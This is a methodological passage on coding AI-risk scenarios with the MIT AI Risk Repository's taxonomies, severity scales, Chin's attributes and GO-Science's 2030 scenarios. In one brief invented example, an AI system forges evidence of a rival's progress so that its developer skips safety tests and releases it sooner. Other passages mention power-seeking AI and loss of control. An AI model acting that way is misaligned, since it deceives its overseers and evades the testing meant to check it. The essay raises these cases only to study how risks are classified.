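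Some cells will be empty because the set is small. If a category makes up a share p of the baseline, the probability that none of n independently chosen scenarios falls in it is (1 − p)^n.

| Share of the baseline | Chance that twenty scenarios all miss it |
|---|---|
| 18% (Human, Intentional, Post-deployment) | 2% |
| 14% (AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment) | 5% |
| 8% (the largest subdomains) | 19% |
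| 5% | 36% |
| 2% | 67% |

Twenty scenarios with no deliberate human misuse after deployment would therefore differ noticeably from the repository. Having no scenario in a combination that holds 2% of the repository's risks would be unremarkable. Twenty scenarios with the repository's distribution and one subdomain code each would cover about 13 of the 24 subdomains on average and leave 11 empty. This average is the sum of each subdomain's probability of appearing at least once.

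Real collections will usually have more gaps than this, because the calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent, and continuations of *AI 2027*, for example, are not.

A set might miss a category by chance, but anyone using the twenty scenarios to prepare for a power cut or an epidemic still needs to know what they leave out.

### Why a cell is empty

An empty cell may reflect a real omission, an implausible combination of categories, or the way the scenarios were coded. The set may also have gaps for which the scheme has no suitable cell.

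The quickest check is whether the definitions allow the combination. The repository's table shows no unintentional risks under disinformation, surveillance and influence (4.1), because the subdomain's definition requires an aim to manipulate. A researcher can exclude such cells from the total before calculating coverage. Combinations that are merely unlikely should stay in the total, because people often write scenarios to explore unlikely events.

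The next check is to recode the set under a different rule. In the invented set, competitive dynamics looks empty when each scenario gets one code but has two scenarios when each can get several, so the gap came from the rule. This check is also useful for pre-deployment cells, because the definition of deployment can determine whether they include a story about a system that only its developer uses. Coding can also fill a cell wrongly, which is why the MIT AI Risk Initiative disregards its language model's high ranking for governance failure in AI governance documents.

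If the cell is still empty, the researcher can check whether the combination is plausible by trying to write a story for it. For example, the repository's table shows no risks in which an AI system intentionally causes competitive dynamics. But an AI system trying to get released sooner could forge evidence that a rival company is months ahead, leading its developer to skip safety tests.

But a coder who didn't know the intended cell might well choose 7.1, because the system works against its developer. So the cell may be empty in the repository because each risk gets one subdomain. If coders could assign a second subdomain, the same story could get both 7.1 and 6.4. If no scenario in a collection has both codes and an AI system acting intentionally, the collection probably has a real gap. Someone who knows the subject should still judge whether the events could happen, since a story can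 fit a cell and make no sense.

Coders may put a scenario that the scheme doesn't cover in an unsuitable cell. Suppose a government bans medical AI and thousands of people die of a disease that a banned system could have cured. No subdomain covers harm from the absence of AI. A coder might put the scenario under governance failure, which would hide the gap by making coverage look more complete. Coders should therefore note every scenario that fits its codes badly, and the researcher should read those notes alongside the list of empty cells.

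### Frequency, probability and importance

The repository's percentages describe how often risks appear in the literature it draws on. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. They add that the right balance between pre- and post-deployment risks would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover. A scenario set that matched the repository's percentages exactly would give each kind of risk the same share of attention that framework writers gave it, and would repeat any gaps in their coverage.

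Coverage differs in other kinds of documents. In CSET's mapping of AI governance documents, the most covered subdomains, apart from governance failure, were attacks on AI systems (2.2) and lack of transparency (7.4). Neither is among the ten most common subdomains in the repository's documents. Devaluation of human effort (6.3) was among the three least covered, although about a third of the repository's documents mention it. The same scenario set could therefore seem to neglect transparency when compared with the governance documents but not when compared with the repository's documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository team cautions that the governance documents are mostly English-language texts from the United States, and that their patterns may not hold elsewhere.

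AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both collections. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that their low coverage in governance documents may reflect a general lack of attention to these subjects. If so, they would be good subjects for new scenarios, because comparing a set of scenarios with existing texts would not reveal that it has too few of them.

Expert ratings are a more direct guide to importance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international experts. According to Noetel's (2026) summary, the experts rated 24 AI risks on probability and severity over three rounds. They placed dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics among the five likely sources of the most severe harm in the next five years. In the repository, these two subdomains appear in only 26% and 21% of documents, and competitive dynamics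 accounts for about 1% of the risks. A researcher who ranked risks by frequency would put toxic content far above competitive dynamics.

Expert opinion doesn't measure probability either, and five years is a short horizon for many scenarios. But expert opinion is at least an estimate of likelihood, unlike a count of database entries.

The best gap to fill also depends on what the scenarios are for. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) select a few scenarios from the many that computer models generate. They look for scenarios that differ from each other and for those that expose a policy's weaknesses.

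The same idea could work for AI scenarios. Suppose a government plans to rely on safety tests before each system's release, and its scenario set has no stories about environmental harm (6.6) or multi-agent risks (7.6). A story for either subdomain would raise coverage equally. But a story in which several AI systems pass their tests separately and then cause a crisis together would show the government how its plan could fail, while a story about a data centre's water use probably would not.

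## What the codes do not record about a scenario

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository leaves out likelihood, severity and interactions between risks. Coding a scenario event by event preserves some of the interactions. But scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, who leads its development, how governments respond, whether society recovers, what benefits AI brings and how the story ends. The two taxonomies have no codes for these features, although a few subdomains, such as governance failure (6.5), touch on them.

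In an invented example, an AI pilot steers a ferry onto rocks in fog. In one version, three passengers break bones, the transport ministry withdraws every AI pilot within a week, and the ferries run safely again by summer. In another, 400 people drown, the ministry does nothing, and the same company's AI pilots keep steering most of the country's ships. A coder would probably give both accidents the same codes: "AI", "Unintentional", "Post-deployment" and 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness).

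These omissions are partly due to how the team chose its documents. It excluded texts that discussed the consequences of AI without specifying risks, so it did not need categories for outcomes in general. The categories also leave out benefits because the database covers only risks.

### Severity

Mylius had a similar problem when he classified the reports in the AI Incident Database. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks, not harms, so it has no category for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property. He thought policymakers would probably want to evaluate these, so he added a severity scale based on CSET's taxonomy of AI harm. The scale covers ten types of harm: bodily harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to other property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, loss of privacy, harm to people's rights, and harm to democratic norms.

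On the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which displays the results, the ratings run from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic").

The two ferry accidents would get different ratings for physical harm. Adding the ten ratings together would be a mistake, because Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm. A table of scenarios could list each scenario's highest rating and the type of harm it refers to.

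The scale needs changes to suit scenarios. Saeri and colleagues drew on it for their expert survey and published some of their thresholds. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1–99 casualties, "severe" extends up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. The 400 drowned passengers would therefore get the same rating as an epidemic that kills 900,000 people. A war that kills two million would get the same rating as the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which almost everyone dies. Incident reports seldom need finer divisions at the top, but a collection of scenarios probably needs separate levels for the collapse of civilisation and for human extinction.

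Some harms fit none of the ten types. In the survey, experts who rated AI welfare had to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which they found difficult. Loss of human agency (5.2) has no obvious type either. If a country's citizens live comfortably under AI systems that they can no longer overrule, a coder might give low ratings to every type except perhaps rights and democratic norms.

### Likelihood

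The surveyed experts estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities within five years if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. Under the same assumption, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five remained above 10%. Likelihood therefore depends on the policy response as well as the type of risk, and the repository's codes do not record the policy response.

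A researcher shouldn't attach the 21.5% estimate to a scenario just because it is coded 7.2. The estimate covers every way dangerous capabilities might cause a catastrophe in those five years. A scenario describes only one of those ways, with its own actors and sequence of events, so it must be less likely. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. It seems better to record a probability only if the scenario's writers give one.

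The experts also judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible. The entity code identifies who or what causes a risk, but a scenario may also emphasize who suffers and who could have prevented the harm.

### Chin's seven attributes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) assigns seven attributes to six broad risks. Chin adapted and expanded the attributes from earlier work on AI risks and harms.

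| Attribute | Levels | What it would add for a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional; unintentional | Little, since the repository has a similar code |
| Entity | Humans; AI; a combination | Separates a joint cause from an unknown one |
| Competency | Competent; incompetent | Whether an AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful |
| Polarity | Single-agent; multi-agent | Whether the harm arises from interactions between several parties |
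| Linearity | Linear; non-linear | Whether feedback or a cascade of small failures matters |
| Reach | Internalized; externalized | Whether people outside the activity suffer |
| Order | First-order; second-order or more | Whether the harm follows from an earlier effect of AI |

Linearity draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in a complex, tightly connected system combine into a disaster even though each part seems to work. In Chin's example of order, mass unemployment caused by automation is a first-order effect, and any political breakdown that follows is second-order.

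These attributes would add a lot to the coding of the invented story in which AI agents run down a country's grain stores and people go hungry. The causal codes for the story as a whole were "Other", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment", which could also describe an entry with no stated cause. Chin's attributes would record a combination of humans and AI, several agents, a non-linear course and harm to outsiders.

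Polarity, linearity, reach and order would be less useful for comparing a terrorist attack with an AI takeover. Chin gives the same values on all four to three of the six risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. The repository's entity and domain codes already distinguish most stories about these three risks.

Some of Chin's choices are also debatable. Chin classifies the harm from CBRN weapons as "internalized", although most victims of an engineered epidemic would have had no part in making or releasing it. For gradual loss of control, the text lists competency and order as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Anyone who borrows the attributes would first need to write coding rules for them.

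Chin also models how each risk could lead to harm, from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI systems with general capabilities, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is people's loss of autonomy. The Domain Taxonomy mixes hazards and harms, so using these three steps as columns would help by letting a coder record both. But each model covers only one possible course of events, and Chin does not estimate its probability or severity.

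Recovery needs its own code, as one of Chin's historical parallels shows. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the American stock market, but share prices rebounded within half an hour. On the expert survey's scale, a financial loss above $100 billion is catastrophic. A coder could therefore enter 5 for the lowest point but would enter a much lower rating after the rebound. Recording both ratings would show how far the market recovered.

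The MIT AI Risk Initiative added Chin's framework to the repository as a source of further risks, but it has not added the framework's other attributes to the Causal Taxonomy.

### Futures of high-level AI

Chin's attributes describe how a harm comes about but include little about the world around it. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) provides more of that context, breaking the future of advanced AI down into three classes and 14 dimensions.

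| Class | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability, diffusion, speed of transition, technical paradigm, accelerant, timeline |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics, dominant risk, technical safety risks |
| Control | Safety techniques, leading actor, region, international governance, corporate governance |

Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. For example, diffusion can be decentralised, multipolar or centralised, and the leading actor can be a coalition, a nation, an institution or an individual. Kilian and colleagues count 47 conditions, but their results table lists 46. Their total of 15,116,544 possible combinations also implies 46, since it comes from four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three.

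They asked people with varying expertise to rate the conditions and received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. A fast takeoff, in which AI improves very suddenly, had the highest impact (0.88 on a scale up to 1) but a likelihood of only 0.45. They then combined the conditions into 1,120 pairs, averaged the ratings within each pair, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups. Each group became the basis for a future:

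- In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive.
- In *Accelerating Change*, blocs of nations compete while technology companies gain power over states.
- In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, general abilities emerge from many simpler systems that communicate with each other.
- In *Emergence*, a non-Western state makes a sudden leap during an arms race.

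The ratings, which predate ChatGPT, are a weak basis for judging how plausible these futures are. The likelihoods for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20–40 years and in over 40 years are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43. These add up to 1.51, but the total should be no more than 1 because only one of the three can happen. Averaging is a poor way to combine likelihoods, because two conditions rated 0.5 average 0.5 even if one makes the other very improbable. The clusters therefore group conditions that have similar scores but may not belong together in a story.

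The dimensions are useful even without the ratings. *AI 2027* resembles *Emergence* in its fast takeoff, arms race, concentrated development and power-seeking AI, but in *AI 2027* an American company takes the lead. A coder could record this difference under region and the similarities under the other dimensions. However, Kilian and colleagues include no dimension for benefits, recovery or the final outcome.

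### The British scenarios for 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed five scenarios in 2023, partly to inform that year's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important and hard to predict.

| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
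|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The GO-Science team consulted over 70 experts. Taking only the two extremes of each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

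GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces these with five new scenarios and adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty. The 2023 version had included job losses under the use of AI. The update scores them separately because people may use AI widely without losing their jobs to it.

These scores would add the pace of progress, the concentration of AI development and the state of international relations to the repository's codes. Because the scores are numbers, they also show how far apart two scenarios are. *AI Disappoints* and *Unpredictable Advanced AI* differ by 13 points out of a possible 20, more than any other pair in the table. This comparison makes the rough simplification that a point matters equally on every scale.

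Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because GO-Science defines the ends of each scale relative to the present. In the 2026 version, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. To compare the two sets, a researcher would need to rescore all ten scenarios on one scale.

Both versions leave out intervention by the UK government so officials can use the scenarios to test their own policies. A coder who finds no policy response in a scenario therefore cannot conclude that its writers expected the government to do nothing.

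### A scenario with little to code

In GO-Science's summary of *AI Disappoints*, AI improves more slowly than many expected, investors look for the next big development, and uptake is mixed. None of the 24 subdomains clearly fits this summary, so coding the set by risk alone would leave the scenario's row blank.

Jaccard distance, the measure based on shared subdomains, would then be 1 between *AI Disappoints* and every scenario with at least one code. But *AI Disappoints* is only 7 points from *AI Disrupts the Workforce* on GO-Science's scores. A future in which AI achieves little and one in which safe AI systems cure most cancers would also both have blank rows, although few readers would call them similar.

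A scenario about a future with little change still receives more codes if it is longer. *Slow Burn*, from the 2026 set, scores 1 for capability, adoption and labour displacement, but it contains passages that fit at least six subdomains.

| What happens in *Slow Burn* | Subdomain |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors can hijack AI agents | 2.2 |
| Hostile states send AI agents to persuade voters online | 4.1 |
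| States launch frequent cyberattacks with AI | 4.2 |
| Many young people depend on AI companions | 5.1 |
| Displaced workers often accept much lower wages | 6.2 |
| AI agents unexpectedly delete emails and documents | 7.3 |
| AI progress slows after 2028 | None |
| A market correction in 2028 slows growth, but the market mostly recovers by 2030 | None |
| Defences against attacks generally keep pace | None |
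| AI helps to discover drugs | None |
| Most sectors lose few jobs | None |

A coder might also add 3.2 for the loss of trust in information and 6.4 for the competition between America and China. That would bring the total to eight subdomains, compared with 17 for the race ending of *AI 2027*. The codes give a misleading impression of *Slow Burn*, because most of them refer to problems that remain limited, while its main events have no code.

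Another scenario, *Open Frontier*, has the same low capability score as *Slow Burn*, but attackers generally outpace defenders and malicious use is widespread. Both scenarios would have codes in domain 4, but a policymaker would want to know that GO-Science's security scores are 4 for *Slow Burn* and 2 for *Open Frontier*.

### Extending the scheme or replacing it

One solution is to keep the repository's codes for the risks in a scenario and add columns for everything else. The table lists eight proposed columns, four of which are borrowed.

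| Column | Possible entries | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI capability from 1 to 5 at a stated date | GO-Science |
| Leading actors | Centralised, multipolar or decentralised; company, state, coalition or individual | Adapted from Kilian and colleagues |
| Causal structure | One agent or several; linear or non-linear | Chin |
| Worst harm | Type and severity, with extra levels at the top | Adapted from Mylius |
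| Recovery | Severity at the end compared with the worst point | New |
| Policy response | None, ineffective, effective, or left out on purpose | New |
| Benefits | The main benefit and who receives it | New |
| Final outcome | People remain in control, lose control or die out | New |

Coders would fill in these columns once per scenario, which adds little work compared with coding every event. Some columns overlap with existing codes, so the two can be checked against each other. If a coder enters both an effective policy response and governance failure (6.5), for example, the story may have two governments or a late recovery, or the coder may have made a mistake. Nobody has measured how far coders agree on the new columns, and they are likely to disagree about what counts as "effective".

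The other solution is to read the scenarios and build a new scheme from how they differ. Its categories would fit the scenarios better and could include features that no existing scheme covers. A team comparing scenarios about AI and employment might learn more from ten categories of job change than from the single subdomain 6.2.

But a scheme derived from the scenarios would also inherit their gaps. GO-Science deliberately left largely favourable futures out of its 2023 set, so categories based on those five scenarios would have had little reason to include one for an AI future that goes well. In 2026, GO-Science added *Augmented Growth* to balance risks and opportunities. In that scenario, the economy booms and international standards keep AI systems mostly secure. The borrowed columns largely avoid this problem because they were developed before their sources' own scenarios were written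 or for another purpose. Like the repository's codes, they are therefore an outside standard when applied to someone else's collection.

A new scheme would also make comparison with the repository and the incident data much harder. These comparisons are imperfect because a scenario, a risk and an incident are different units, so losing them would not by itself rule out a new scheme. But the loss would be large, and the researcher could avoid it by adding the new categories as extra columns.

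Extending the scheme is therefore the better choice for a collection about the dangers of AI. If a collection is mainly about growth, jobs or public services, the repository's codes may be nearly the same for every scenario, and GO-Science's six scores would probably be more useful. Researchers can check this with little effort by coding five very different scenarios with the extended scheme. If only the added columns distinguish the scenarios, researchers can leave out the repository's codes.
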